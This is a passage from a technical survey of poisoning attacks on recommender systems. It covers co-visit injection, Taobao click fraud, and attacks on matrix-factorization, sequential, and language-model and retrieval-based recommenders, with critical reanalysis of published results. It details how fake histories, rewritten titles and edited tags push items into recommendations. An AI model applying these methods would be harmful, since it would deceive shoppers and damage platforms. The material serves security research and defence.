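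The last row shows that the protection may not work against an attack designed for it. An account that has rated only the target is useless to an attacker under cosine similarity, but it is the closest of the three accounts by distance. The experiment did not cover this case because its fake users had about as many ratings as an average real user.

### How co-visit counts become recommendations

Co-visit recommenders produce lists such as "people who viewed this also viewed". Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, studied what happens when an attacker inflates the counts behind these lists. The score for two items is

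s(i, j) = c(i, j) / f(w(i), w(j)),

where c(i, j) is the number of times that the same person visited both, and w is an item's total number of visits. In the formula YouTube had published, f is the product w(i) × w(j). Amazon's published method amounts to the square root of that product. Dividing by f prevents the most visited items from appearing on every page.

Yang and colleagues call the item whose page is being viewed the anchor. With the product formula, the anchor's own visits affect all candidates on that page equally, so the ranking depends only on the fraction of each candidate's visits that came with a visit to the anchor. For an item with 10,000 visits, 200 of them shared with the anchor, this fraction is 2%. The table shows how many false co-visits a target with no real ones would need to overtake that item.

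| Target's existing visits | Product formula | Square-root formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 21 | 66 |
| 100,000 | 2,041 | 635 |

The correction that gives obscure items a chance of being recommended therefore also makes them easy to promote. YouTube's system limited this by excluding items with fewer visits than a threshold, so an attacker promoting a new item also has to bring its total visits up to that threshold.

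### Dividing a limited number of false visits

An attacker with a fixed number of false co-visits, M, has to decide which anchors to use. Let m(j) be the number needed to get the target onto anchor j's list, and let q(j) be the chance that a random visit to the site is a visit to j, estimated from its past popularity. The attacker's problem is to

choose a set of anchors that maximises the sum of q(j), while the sum of m(j) is at most M.

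Choosing which anchors to target with a limited number of false co-visits is a knapsack problem. A good approximate solution is to take the anchors with the most visitors per false co-visit.

| Anchor | Visitors | False co-visits needed | Visitors per false co-visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 90 | 100 |
| B | 4,000 | 30 | 133 |
| C | 3,500 | 25 | 140 |
| D | 3,000 | 40 | 75 |

Choosing the most popular anchor first uses 90 co-visits on A and reaches 9,000 visitors, while choosing B, C and D uses 95 co-visits and reaches 10,500.

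Yang and colleagues calculate m(j) separately for each anchor. This omits the effect of each false visit on all the other anchors' pages, where it lowers the target's fraction by raising its total, w. With the product formula and rivals at 2%, a target whose visits are each paired with a single anchor can hold a place on fewer than 50 pages at once, however many false visits the attacker makes. The square-root formula has no such limit, but each additional page increases the number of false visits needed for the others.

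In a simulation with 100,000 items and 5,000 false co-visits, this method did better than choosing the most popular anchors or random ones. An attacker who knew all the counts did best. One who saw only the recommendation lists achieved almost a third as much, by estimating popularity from the number of reviews and correcting the estimates as the lists changed. An attack that relied on view counts was about 40% less effective when visitors saw a rounded range instead of the exact number.

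The attack depends on the way this type of recommender counts, as its poor results on Fang and colleagues' random-walk recommender suggest.

### Tests on live services

Yang and colleagues then tried the attack on five real websites for three weeks, aiming to promote 20 items and demote 20 on each. They kept the tests small, reported them to the companies, and used only false page views because false purchases would have been too expensive.

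On YouTube, the attack made about 2,400 false co-visits every 12 hours, for a total of roughly 100,000. It succeeded on more than half of the chosen anchor videos, and each promoted video appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos on average. Those videos had more than 600,000 views between them. These are past views, so they indicate how many people might see the promoted video in future, not how many did. The anchors each had between 500 and 10,000 views, because more popular ones would have taken more computing power and time than were available.

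The attack was less effective on the other sites. On eBay, which did not display view counts, it selected fewer anchors and succeeded on a smaller share of them. On Yelp, the average promoted restaurant got onto the lists of more than 20 others, although each list held only three names. Some entries on Yelp's lists never moved, possibly because they were paid placements. On LinkedIn, the average promoted person was added to about 15 lists. Amazon replaced the "also viewed" list with one based on purchases once a product had sold about five times, and Yang and colleagues excluded those products from their results.

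Demoting an item on YouTube took more fake visits than promoting one, because an attacker can push an item off a list only by raising several others above it.

The paper describes no comparison group of similar items that were not attacked. The anchors shared a category or keywords with the target, so a few of the appearances could have happened without the attack. Chance is unlikely to explain 200 lists per video, but it is a more serious concern for demotion, because items drop off such lists for many reasons.

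These results are also nearly ten years old. Google researchers had by then described a deep-learning recommender for YouTube, and Yang and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether their attack would work on it. The tests show that several large services then used co-visit counts that attackers could manipulate, but the tests are poor evidence about those services today.

### What real sellers do

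The best evidence that real sellers use similar manipulation comes from Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. In *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) described a "Ride Item's Coattails" attack, in which false clicks create a link between a popular product and a low-quality one. The recommender then shows the low-quality product to people interested in the popular one. In *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), some of them Alibaba staff, call this a common form of fraud on Taobao. They say that organised groups of paid workers usually carry it out, with each worker clicking on several popular products as well as the target.

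Yu and colleagues studied a Taobao dataset that links 996,090 customers to 381,611 products through about 3.1 million connections. Of these connections, 0.62% (about 19,000) are labelled fraudulent, 3.53% are labelled legitimate, and the rest are unlabelled. The share of fraud on the site could therefore be much higher or lower than 0.62%.

The labels also come from mixed sources. Taobao's experts assigned some by hand, others came from dense clusters of clicks that the experts suspected but weren't sure about, and others came from buyers and sellers whom the researchers hired to simulate attacks. The data is good evidence that the practice exists, but it doesn't show how well the practice works, because Yu and colleagues measured how accurately they could detect the clicks, not how many extra recommendations or sales the clicks produced.

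The Taobao attack, co-visit injection and the segment attack all exploit the same weakness by creating false links between items. In that sense the Taobao sellers tailor their clicks to one kind of recommender, but Yu and colleagues don't describe them using gradients, as UNAttack does, or calculating how to allocate visits. Attaching a product to whatever is popular is close to the simple method that the optimised attack beat in the 2017 simulation. It may still suit sellers better, because anyone can see which products are popular, while co-visit counts are hidden.

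This evidence probably makes real attacks look cruder than they are, because investigators find groups of accounts that click on the same products in large numbers. An optimised attack that needed fewer clicks would be more likely to be among the 96% of connections that nobody has labelled.

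## What weak points do they expose in recommenders that learn embeddings, sequences or language?

Fake data can affect a recommender that learns embeddings only by changing the numbers that training produces, because the recommender keeps no list of neighbours or co-visits for an attacker to get onto. The attacker's method depends on what the model learns from, such as ratings, the order of clicks, or the wording of titles and descriptions.

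### The users who matter most in matrix factorization

In matrix factorization, an item's embedding depends on the users who have rated it, and some of them affect it far more than others. S-attack, the attack in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, exploits this. It uses the same ranking loss as Fang and colleagues' random-walk attack, but sums it over the 400 most influential users instead of all users.

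To find these users, the attacker estimates how the predictions for the target would change if one rating were removed. Retraining the model without each rating in turn would take too long, so S-attack uses an influence function, as LOKI does, to estimate the change in the parameters, and multiplies it by the gradient of the prediction with respect to those parameters. The attacker adds up the sizes of these changes over everyone's predictions for the target. Doing this for all of one person's ratings gives that person's influence.

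The estimate can rank users wrongly when the target has few ratings. Suppose three people have rated the target in a one-factor model with a penalty L of 1, and training gives the target a factor v of 1.84. The table shows how far v would fall without each person in turn if the other users' factors stayed the same.

| User | Factor | Rating of target | Estimated fall in v | True fall in v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
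| A | 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.5 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A matters most, but the estimate ranks C first. A's rating carries so much weight that training has already moved v to fit it, leaving only a small error on that rating, and the estimate depends on that error.

The researchers tested S-attack on Yelp reviews and Amazon digital music, with 20 fillers per fake user. The table shows HR@10 for random targets. The first two attacks are Li and colleagues' two versions, and the last three use the ranking loss with different groups of users.

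| Attack | Yelp, 0.3% | Yelp, 1% | Yelp, 5% | Music, 0.3% | Music, 1% | Music, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| Li and colleagues', gradient ascent | 0.0224 | 0.4162 | 0.6442 | 0.0107 | 0.1803 | 0.5702 |
| Li and colleagues', disguised | 0.0261 | 0.4101 | 0.6431 | 0.0138 | 0.1985 | 0.5731 |
| Ranking loss, all users | 0.0619 | 0.4323 | 0.6806 | 0.0498 | 0.2492 | 0.5832 |
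| Ranking loss, 400 random users | 0.0258 | 0.4173 | 0.6532 | 0.0141 | 0.2054 | 0.5653 |
| Ranking loss, 400 influential users | 0.0643 | 0.4415 | 0.6813 | 0.0543 | 0.2567 | 0.6021 |

Optimising for the 400 influential users, who are only 3.5% of the Yelp users, worked about as well as optimising for everyone. Optimising for 400 random users instead removed most of the benefit of the ranking loss. The influence estimate therefore identifies influential users, even if it sometimes ranks them wrongly.

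Tailoring made a large difference only when there were few fake users. With 35 fake users on Yelp, S-attack reached nearly three times as many people as Li and colleagues' gradient ascent, but with 115 it reached only 6% more. Gradient ascent chose its fillers at random in this test and still put the target in 42% of lists. The average Yelp item has 20 ratings, so 115 top ratings can easily outweigh the real ones. The experiment included no model-agnostic attacks, which might have done almost as well with the larger numbers of fake users.

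Users' uneven influence seems to come more from the data than from matrix factorization. When the researchers selected influential users for the random-walk attack as well, its hit ratio rose only slightly, from 0.2067 to 0.2125 on the music data with 1% fake users, so a small group of users was again enough to guide the attack. The attacker also did not need to know the length of the victim's embeddings, because a wrong guess made little difference.

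### Working backwards from a compromised neural model

Neural matrix factorization takes the identities of a user and an item as its input. Huang and colleagues write that the gradient disappears before it reaches this input, and that retraining the network after every small change to the fake data would take too long. They therefore worked backwards from a trained model, in which the items that get high scores for a user tend to be ones the user has already chosen. If an attacker can build a model that recommends the target item widely, its scores for a fake user suggest which clicks might have produced that model.

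The attack creates fake users one at a time:

1. Add a fake user who has clicked only the target, and train a copy of the victim in the ordinary way.
2. Continue training with an extra loss that falls as the target rises in real users' lists. The result is called the poison model.
3. Take the poison model's scores for the fake user, multiply each by that item's selection weight, and keep the highest as fillers.
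4. Lower the selection weights of those fillers, so that later fake users are more likely to link the target to other items.

For each real user, the main part of the extra loss in step 2 is

the larger of log(score of the last item in the top K) − log(score of the target) and −κ.

If the last item scores 0.3 and the target 0.1, this is 1.1. It reaches zero when the two scores are equal. With κ set to 1, as in the experiments, it stops falling once the target's score is about 2.7 times the last item's. The attacker therefore gains nothing by pushing the target further up the lists of people who already see it.

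Training on the chosen clicks may not reproduce the poison model, so the method has to be tested experimentally. Huang and colleagues tested it on two MovieLens datasets and on Last.fm, a dataset of music listeners and the artists they have tagged. The table shows HR@10 with 5% fake users, each with 30 filler items.

| Data and targets | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | Li and colleagues' | Huang and colleagues' |
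|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K, random | 0.0025 | 0.0078 | 0.0081 | 0.0090 | 0.0151 |
| MovieLens 100K, unpopular | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 | 0.0033 | 0.0206 |
| Last.fm, random | 0.0024 | 0.0216 | 0.0176 | 0.0210 | 0.0243 |
| Last.fm, unpopular | 0.0003 | 0.0118 | 0.0094 | 0.0118 | 0.0161 |
| MovieLens 1M, random | 0.0017 | 0.0069 | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0099 |
| MovieLens 1M, unpopular | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.0034 | 0.0029 | 0.0060 |

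On MovieLens 100K, the tailored attack used 47 fake users to get an unpopular film into the top ten for about 19 people, while the best of the other attacks reached three. On Last.fm, random profiles achieved 89% of the tailored attack's hit ratio for random targets. The weakness on Last.fm lies mostly in the sparse data, while on MovieLens the attacker gained much more from a model of the recommender.

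Li and colleagues' attack did worse than both model-agnostic attacks for random targets on MovieLens 1M, even though one branch of the victim model works like plain matrix factorization.

The attack depends more on data than on knowing the network's exact design, but it works almost as well with only part of the data. When the attacker had 30% of the ratings in MovieLens 1M, the hit ratio was 0.0092, compared with 0.0099 with all of them. On MovieLens 100K, it was 0.0150 when the attacker assumed the wrong number of layers and 0.0151 with the correct number. The layer experiment is a narrow test of transfer, since the victim was still neural matrix factorization and only the depth of one branch changed.

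Huang and colleagues also tested the attacks without the automatic rating of the target. The other attacks then had no effect, but theirs still raised the hit ratio from 0.0025 to 0.0064. However, the poison model could still select the target as one of a fake user's items, and its training made that likely, so the result does not show that the fillers alone can promote the target.

### How evenly spread embeddings help a promoted item

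Contrastive learning is an extra training task that many graph recommenders now use, including SGL and SimGCL. The recommender makes two altered versions of its data or embeddings. It then trains each user's or item's two versions to be similar to each other and different from everything else. For a user or item p, the usual loss, InfoNCE, is

−log [exp(s(p′, p″)/τ) / the sum over all n of exp(s(p′, n″)/τ)],

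where p′ and p″ are the two versions of its embedding, n runs over users and items, s is cosine similarity and τ is a constant. The numerator pulls the two versions of p together, and the denominator pushes p away from the rest.

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks*, found that this repulsion makes individual items easier to promote. Ordinary training pulls users towards the items they choose, so users gather around popular items. Obscure items mostly serve as examples of what people did not choose, so they end up far away. Contrastive learning spreads everything out, which brings obscure items closer to some users.

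If six users on a circle lie within a 60-degree arc, an item opposite the middle of that arc is at least 150 degrees from all of them. If the six are evenly spaced, every item is within 30 degrees of at least one user. This also suggests a limit to the effect, because an item that gets into a tight cluster is close to every user, which is impossible when the users are spread evenly around the circle.

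Wang and colleagues' attack, CLeaR, tries to spread the embeddings out. In a clustered model, a few patterns dominate the embedding table, with much larger singular values than the rest. One part of CLeaR's objective weakens the strongest pattern, and the other raises the target item's score relative to the last item in each user's list.

The attacker estimates the strongest pattern in the embedding table by multiplying a random vector by the table and then by the table's transpose. This moves the vector closer to that pattern and takes less computation than finding all the singular values.

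The theoretical argument for the first part is incomplete. Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the contrastive loss that depends on the singular values, then treat minimising the bound as equivalent to minimising the loss. But lowering an upper bound does not necessarily lower the loss.

The table shows HR@50 on Epinions, a product-review dataset, with 1% fake users. All five victim models use LightGCN to combine embeddings, and the last four add contrastive learning in different ways.

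| Victim | Random attack | Best of seven other attacks | CLeaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN | 0.0042 | 0.0093 | 0.0095 |
| SSL4Rec | 0.0082 | 0.0512 | 0.0556 |
| SGL | 0.0151 | 0.0289 | 0.0415 |
| SimGCL | 0.0117 | 0.0311 | 0.0342 |
| XSimGCL | 0.0161 | 0.0458 | 0.0470 |

The random attack tests the weakness most cleanly because the attacker did not fit it to any of the models. It put the target in two to four times as many lists when the victim used contrastive learning, which suggests that the weakness comes from the training method rather than from collaborative data in general. The difference was smaller on MovieLens 1M, where the hit ratio was 0.0020 for LightGCN and 0.0021 to 0.0040 for the other models.

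Xie and colleagues' later results suggest the opposite, since RevAdv raised the hit ratio on MovieLens 1M less for SGL and SimGCL than for LightGCN. The choice of target items may explain the difference. Xie and colleagues' targets already appeared in 4% of LightGCN's lists before the attack, while Wang and colleagues' targets appeared in almost none of the contrastive models' lists. Spreading out the embeddings should mainly help items that start far from every user.

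It is also uncertain how much CLeaR gains from increasing the spread. With only that part of the objective, its hit ratio was 0.0168 on SGL and 0.0094 on SimGCL, about the same as with random fake users. Adding it to the part that promotes the target improved the result by 89% on SGL but by only 13% on SimGCL.

An attacker can exploit contrastive training without reproducing it. On DouBan, another ratings dataset, Wang and colleagues used LightGCN or NGCF, an older graph recommender without contrastive learning, to compute the fake users. The attack kept between 77% and 94% of its hit ratio against the four contrastive recommenders.

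### Exploiting the order of clicks

SASRec, a widely used sequential recommender, computes each user's embedding from the sequence of items in their history instead of storing a fixed one, so the embedding changes with every click.

A fake user can therefore influence Alice only by changing how the model continues a history like hers, not by having an embedding close to hers. A fake history in which a cookbook follows a crime novel gives the model an example of recommending the cookbook to people who have just bought the novel. Reversing the two books would give it an example of recommending the novel to people who have just bought the cookbook, which wouldn't help the cookbook's seller. A recommender that ignores order would treat both histories alike.

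Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, introduced DDSP, the attack that did well in Xie and colleagues' tests. Its attacker trains a SASRec surrogate on 10% of the real histories and uses it to write fake ones item by item. Left alone, a surrogate trained to favour the target puts it into the fake histories again and again. This looks suspicious and leaves less room for links to other items. DDSP therefore gives each possible history the score

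(1 − λ) × (average predicted score of its items) + λ × (average distance between the items' embeddings),

and keeps the histories that score best. The second part favours varied histories, which link the target to a wider range of items.

DDSP also replaces the usual ranking loss with the squared difference between the target's score and the score of each item in the user's list. Reducing this difference raises the target's score but lowers the scores of preferred items that start above it, although Zhao and colleagues argue that it promotes them together. For example, if a preferred item scores 3 and the target 1, the user's embedding has length 1 and the step size is 0.1, one step raises the target to 1.4 and lowers the preferred item to 2.6. The advantage over a ranking loss is that the push stops when the two scores are equal. The surrogate's ordinary training runs at the same time and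 helps keep the preferred item's score up.

The table shows HR@10 for one unpopular product in two Amazon datasets, with 1% fake users. CL4SRec is a sequential recommender with contrastive learning, and SSL-attack uses a generative adversarial network to produce fake histories.

| Attack | Beauty, SASRec | Beauty, CL4SRec | Sports, SASRec | Sports, CL4SRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0001 | about 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
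| Bandwagon | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.0009 |
| CLeaR | 0.0351 | 0.0034 | 0.0298 | 0.0185 |
| SSL-attack | 0.0245 | 0.0267 | 0.0287 | 0.0327 |
| DDSP | 0.0429 | 0.0317 | 0.0594 | 0.0407 |

Tailored attacks outperform agnostic ones by an unusually large margin here. On the beauty data, DDSP, a tailored attack, used 224 fake accounts against SASRec and got the product into the top ten for about 960 people, while the agnostic bandwagon attack did so for about seven.

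Ignoring the order of clicks can't fully explain why the agnostic attacks failed. CLeaR ignores it too, yet it reached 82% of DDSP's hit ratio on SASRec with the beauty data. On CL4SRec it reached only 11%, which is surprising for an attack designed to exploit contrastive learning. The two attacks that generate histories in order lost much less of their effectiveness when the victim model changed.

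*AlignPoison* tests the effect of a single link more directly. It attacks generative recommenders that use a small language model to produce the short series of codes identifying the next product. It compares two kinds of fake history, each making up 1% of the training data. One was a run of random items followed by the target. The other had a popular trigger item inserted just before the target.

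They then measured how much more often the target appeared in the top ten for people whose last choice was the trigger. The table gives the increase in percentage points. Its last row is for the full attack, which also chooses the items that come before the trigger.

| Fake histories | Industrial products | Office products | Short videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, target | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
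| Random items, trigger, target | 43.3 | 33.5 | 9.8 |
| Chosen items, trigger, target | 52.4 | 33.9 | 23.0 |

In one example, a customer has looked at cutting oil, an angle gauge and a digital caliper. The clean model leaves a particular metal clamp out of its top 50 suggestions, but the poisoned model ranks it first.

These figures apply only to people who have just chosen the trigger, so the total audience depends on the trigger's popularity. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of order from that of co-occurrence, because the first kind of history omits the trigger instead of placing it elsewhere.

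The simple pattern produced most of the effect on industrial and office products. Fitting the earlier items to the recommender mattered more on the video data and in smaller attacks. With 0.5% fake histories, this fitting raised the gain on industrial products from 19.9 points to 36.7.

The attacker chooses items that the recommender frequently recommends and after which the clean model already ranks the trigger highly. On office products, with 0.5% fake histories, using both signals raised the target's appearances in the top three by 16.6 points, compared with 11.2 points using only the trigger's ranking and 4.8 points using only recommendation frequency.

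The link between trigger and target is a general weakness of collaborative data. Mao and colleagues used it against recommenders that ignore order, and found that it still had some effect when only some of the fake profiles contained both items. Sequential models also use the order of items, so the attacker can reach people just after they choose a particular item.

### What counts as training in a language-model recommender?

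When a recommender uses a large language model, its output depends on more than the parameters it learns from users' behaviour. The model's developer has already trained it on general text. The operator may then fine-tune it on users' histories, written out as sentences, and give it a hidden prompt with instructions. Some systems also retrieve item descriptions from a database and add them to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation.

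| What an attacker changes | How | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Users' histories | Fake accounts | After the next fine-tuning |
| An item's title | Editing the seller's own listing | After the next fine-tuning, and also whenever the title appears in a prompt |
| Descriptions or tags in a searchable database | Editing a listing or adding tags | When the database updates, without retraining |

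In the two-part optimisation problem that defines ordinary poisoning, false data acts through the parameters θ, so only changes to fine-tuning data fit that definition. In a retrieval-based system, θ can stay the same while the text around it changes. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) gives the harmless example of a film winning an award, which the recommender can take into account without retraining. A false claim could enter in the same way.

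Researchers still call this poisoning because the false text stays in the database and can affect many users. The term "model-intrinsic" fits less well, however, because there may be no new training to exploit. An attacker can instead tailor the text to how the system compares and reads descriptions.

### Rewriting titles and adding fake histories

*Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents PUDA, an attack that combines edited item titles with fake histories. The attacker knows neither the victim model nor its prompt, but has 20% of the real interactions and can submit a limited number of histories to see what the victim recommends.

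The attack first looks for a substitute for the operator's prompt. GPT-4o generates several instructions that might explain the observed histories. The attacker scores each by how well a surrogate model predicts people's next choices with it, then combines and alters the best ones until the score stops improving. The resulting instruction works well but may not be the operator's. The attacker then trains the surrogate on real histories and on the victim's answers to altered histories.

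Next, GPT-4o rewrites the target's title in the style of popular or frequently recommended items. The new title must stay close to the old one in meaning and in wording. Similarity in wording is the number of words the two titles share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Turning "Rose Hand Cream" into "Luxury Rose Hand Cream" gives 3/4, which is above the minimum of 0.7 for beauty products. Adding "Gift" as well gives 3/5, which is too low.

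Finally, the attacker builds fake histories that start with a popular item. At each step, the attacker adds the item that keeps the history closest to an average real one, choosing from the surrogate's suggestions, the targets and the most popular items.

Zhao and colleagues used a surrogate model with one billion parameters and a victim model with three billion. Fake users made up 2% of the total, and the targets were five of the least popular items. The table converts the published HR@50 figures into approximate numbers of people. PuncAttack, one of the simpler attacks compared, inserts punctuation into titles.

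| Attack | Amazon beauty | Goodreads books | Steam games |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 0 | 25 |
| PuncAttack, titles only | 10 | 4 | 38 |
| PuncAttack and random fake users | 13 | 3 | 44 |
| PUDA | 37 | 4 | 49 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that PUDA substantially improves the targets' exposure, but the absolute effect was tiny. On the beauty data, about 800 fake accounts reached only 24 more people out of 40,000. On Goodreads, PUDA did no better than stray punctuation.

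The results suggest that a language-model recommender reacts to titles, which a recommender based only on clicks would ignore. On Steam, the number of people rose from 25 to 38 after a change in punctuation alone. But editing titles this way seems to gain an attacker very little, and adding random fake users changed the numbers only slightly.

These results differ sharply from those in *AlignPoison*, although both attacks used language models with one to three billion parameters. One reason is that *AlignPoison* measured success only among people who had just chosen the trigger, whereas PUDA tried to promote very unpopular items to everyone without a fixed trigger.

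### Changing the text that a recommender retrieves

Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025), in *Poison-RAG*, attacked a retrieval-based film recommender without creating fake users. The system turns each film's title, genres, tags and description into an embedding. It represents each user as a weighted average of the embeddings of films in their history, finds the films closest to that average, and has a language model rank them. Changing a film's text to resemble that of films a group of users has watched should therefore move the film up their lists.

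The attacker may change only tags, and wants to promote obscure films and demote popular ones. For an obscure film i, the attacker scores each possible tag t as

log(share of t among popular films' tags / share of t among obscure films' tags) × (similarity of t to film i).

For a popular film, the attacker swaps the two shares. If a tag is four times as common among popular films as among obscure ones and its similarity to an obscure film is 0.5, it scores 0.69. A tag that is only twice as common but has a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.62. The attacker computes the similarities with BERT, an older language model, and doesn't need access to the recommender's own model.

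Nazary and colleagues compared "local" attacks, which take each film's new tags from similar films, with "global" attacks, which take them from one pool for the whole catalogue. They tested both on a small MovieLens set with 365 users and 3,079 films, about 70% of which had no tags. They repeated the test after a language model had written a description of every film. The table shows how often the retrieved list contained a film of the given kind that the user had chosen, before and after the attacker changed one tag per film.

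| Films | Descriptions | No attack | Local attack | Global attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | Original | 0.323 | 0.302 | 0.401 |
| Popular | Generated | 0.375 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Obscure | Original | 0.091 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| Obscure | Generated | 0.091 | 0.046 | 0.046 |

The local attack demoted popular films, but it also demoted the obscure films it was meant to promote. The figures for obscure films are all multiples of 1/66, so the fall from 0.091 to 0.046 probably means that the system found three such films instead of six. With the original text, the global attack also made popular films more prominent instead of less.

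Demotion attacks were much stronger when every film had a generated description. Nazary and colleagues still suggest generated text as a partial defence, mainly because moderately popular films did better with it.

We can infer little from this experiment about what a single seller could achieve, because the attacker changed tags across the catalogue. A seller who can edit only one listing would have to promote that item, which is the harder task and the one at which the attack failed. The attack exploits the model's reliance on text that outsiders can edit, so removing every fake account would not fix the weakness.

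## How much do the attacks damage recommendations in general?

An attack that promotes one item can leave the other recommendations almost as accurate as before. In Lam and Riedl's tests, for example, the mean absolute error never rose by more than 0.023 points. A test of whether tailored attacks do more damage therefore needs to separate attacks meant to harm the whole system from those that harm it only as a side effect.

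### One formula for both goals

Li and colleagues put both goals into the score that their gradient method maximises:

μ₁ × (disturbance) + μ₂ × (target score),

where disturbance = the sum, over every user and every film that the user has not rated, of (prediction after the attack − prediction before it)²,

and target score = the sum, over all users and target films, of w × (prediction after the attack).

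Li and colleagues call an attack that seeks only to disturb predictions an availability attack, because it aims to make the system useless. An integrity attack seeks only to change the target score, and a hybrid attack combines the two goals. If μ₁, the weight on disturbance, is negative, the attacker is penalized for disturbing other predictions, which Li and colleagues describe as leaving a "light trace".

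When the attacker wanted only to disturb recommendations (μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 0), gradient ascent disturbed them the most, and the version that disguises the fake users disturbed them slightly less. Both tailored attacks did more damage than fake users with random ratings of random films, although that is a weak baseline.

Adding a second goal, lowering one film's rating (μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = −1), reduced the disturbance only slightly. This suggests that an attacker can pursue both goals with little loss of disturbance, but weights of equal size do not give the goals equal influence. The dataset has 138,000 users and 27,000 films, or about 3.7 billion pairs, nearly all of them unrated. If a typical prediction moves by 0.1, the disturbance is about 37 million. Lowering one film by a full point for everyone, with w set to 2 as in the experiments, adds only 276,000 to the attacker's objective, so an attacker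 with these weights has little reason to give up disturbance to lower the film's rating.

Li and colleagues used the light-trace setting to promote a film (μ₁ = −1, μ₂ = 1), and both versions of their attack moved the film's rating more effectively than random fake users did. But the formula counts changes to the target film's own predicted ratings as part of the disturbance. For a user who has not rated the target, raising its prediction by D points adds 2D to the attacker's total and subtracts D². The total is highest when D is 1, so the attacker would stop at about one point even if no other film were affected. A weaker push in this setting therefore does not necessarily result from limiting changes to other films.

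Li and colleagues report the disturbance as a root mean square error, but they measure the distance from the clean model's predictions, not from people's real ratings. The two distances can differ greatly. Suppose the clean model has a root mean square error of 0.8 and the attack moves its predictions by 0.3 in directions unrelated to its existing mistakes. The error would then become √(0.8² + 0.3²), or about 0.85, so a disturbance of 0.3 would raise the error by only about 0.05.

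### Why a promoter may want other recommendations to stay accurate

A general decline in quality could expose a promotion attack. Nguyen Thanh, Quach and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning GNN-based Recommender Systems with Generative Surrogate-based Attacks*, call accuracy on other items "equally crucial to the success of a poison attack", though they admit this seems counterintuitive. Several of them also wrote the 2024 survey that describes tailored attacks as substantially damaging the model.

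GSPAttack, developed by Nguyen Thanh and colleagues, targets recommenders built on graph neural networks. It trains a surrogate model and generates fake users and their interactions in the same process, while trying to preserve the correlations between real users and items. The researchers report that it promoted items better than every attack they compared it with on four datasets. They also report "competent recommendation performance", which could still mean some loss of accuracy.

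DDSP, Zhao and colleagues' attack on sequential recommenders, has the same aim. It replaces the usual ranking loss, which they argue reduces accuracy by lowering the scores of the items in a user's list as it raises the target's.

The side effects were measured by hiding the last item in each customer's history and checking whether the recommender put it in the top ten. The table shows the share of customers for whom it did, with 1% fake users. A higher figure means better recommendations.

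| Victim and data | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | CLeaR | SSL-attack | DDSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec, beauty | 0.0770 | 0.0730 | 0.0742 | 0.0727 | 0.0711 | 0.0732 |
| CL4SRec, beauty | 0.0756 | 0.0727 | 0.0720 | 0.0724 | 0.0372 | 0.0733 |
| SASRec, sports | 0.0368 | 0.0350 | 0.0357 | 0.0348 | 0.0359 | 0.0355 |
| CL4SRec, sports | 0.0369 | 0.0348 | 0.0359 | 0.0365 | 0.0362 | 0.0364 |
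| SASRec, toys | 0.0833 | 0.0801 | 0.0815 | 0.0813 | 0.0825 | 0.0817 |
| CL4SRec, toys | 0.0827 | 0.0798 | 0.0806 | 0.0797 | 0.0797 | 0.0800 |

Tailored attacks do not necessarily do more general damage than random ones. Random fake users reduced accuracy more than DDSP in all six tests, by 4% to 6% compared with 1% to 5%. On the beauty data with SASRec, about 90 customers lost a correct suggestion under the random attack and about 85 under DDSP. DDSP showed the target to about 960 customers, compared with about two for the random attack.

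Little of DDSP's damage came from the target item displacing other recommendations. On average, a place in a top-ten list held the customer's hidden purchase 0.77% of the time, so losing 960 places to the target would remove only about seven correct recommendations. The rest of the damage probably came from training on false histories, which would also explain why random false histories did as much harm.

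This weakens Zhao and colleagues' explanation of how attacks reduce accuracy. The two losses conflict in the attacker's surrogate, while the victim trains with its ordinary loss throughout. The attacker's choice of loss can affect the victim only through the fake histories it produces.

Zhao and colleagues say that DDSP has the lowest impact on accuracy, which is nearly always true of a simpler version that chooses the best next item at each step. The version in the table keeps several possible histories before choosing one. In all six tests, it promoted the target to more people than the simpler version did but also reduced accuracy more. In three of them, it did more general damage than the bandwagon attack.

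The largest loss in the table came from SSL-attack, which halved CL4SRec's accuracy on the beauty data. DDSP got the target shown to more people in the same test with a smaller loss, so stronger promotion does not explain the damage. SSL-attack reduced the same recommender's accuracy by only 2% on sports products and 4% on toys. The beauty result may reflect an unstable training run, or it may show that a promotion attack can occasionally do great harm by accident.

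### Teaching the model the opposite of a user's taste

The clearest evidence of deliberate damage to recommendations in general comes from federated recommenders. In each training round, the server sends the current model to a sample of users' devices. Each device trains the model on its owner's data and sends back an update, and the server averages the updates. The server never receives the users' data, so an attacker can falsify either the data or the update.

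Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *FedAttack*, studied an attacker who wants the whole service to get worse, perhaps on behalf of a competitor. They built the attack on negative sampling, a standard part of training. A device pairs each item its owner chose (the positive) with one the owner did not choose (the negative), and the training loss for the pair is

−log σ(score of the positive − score of the negative), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

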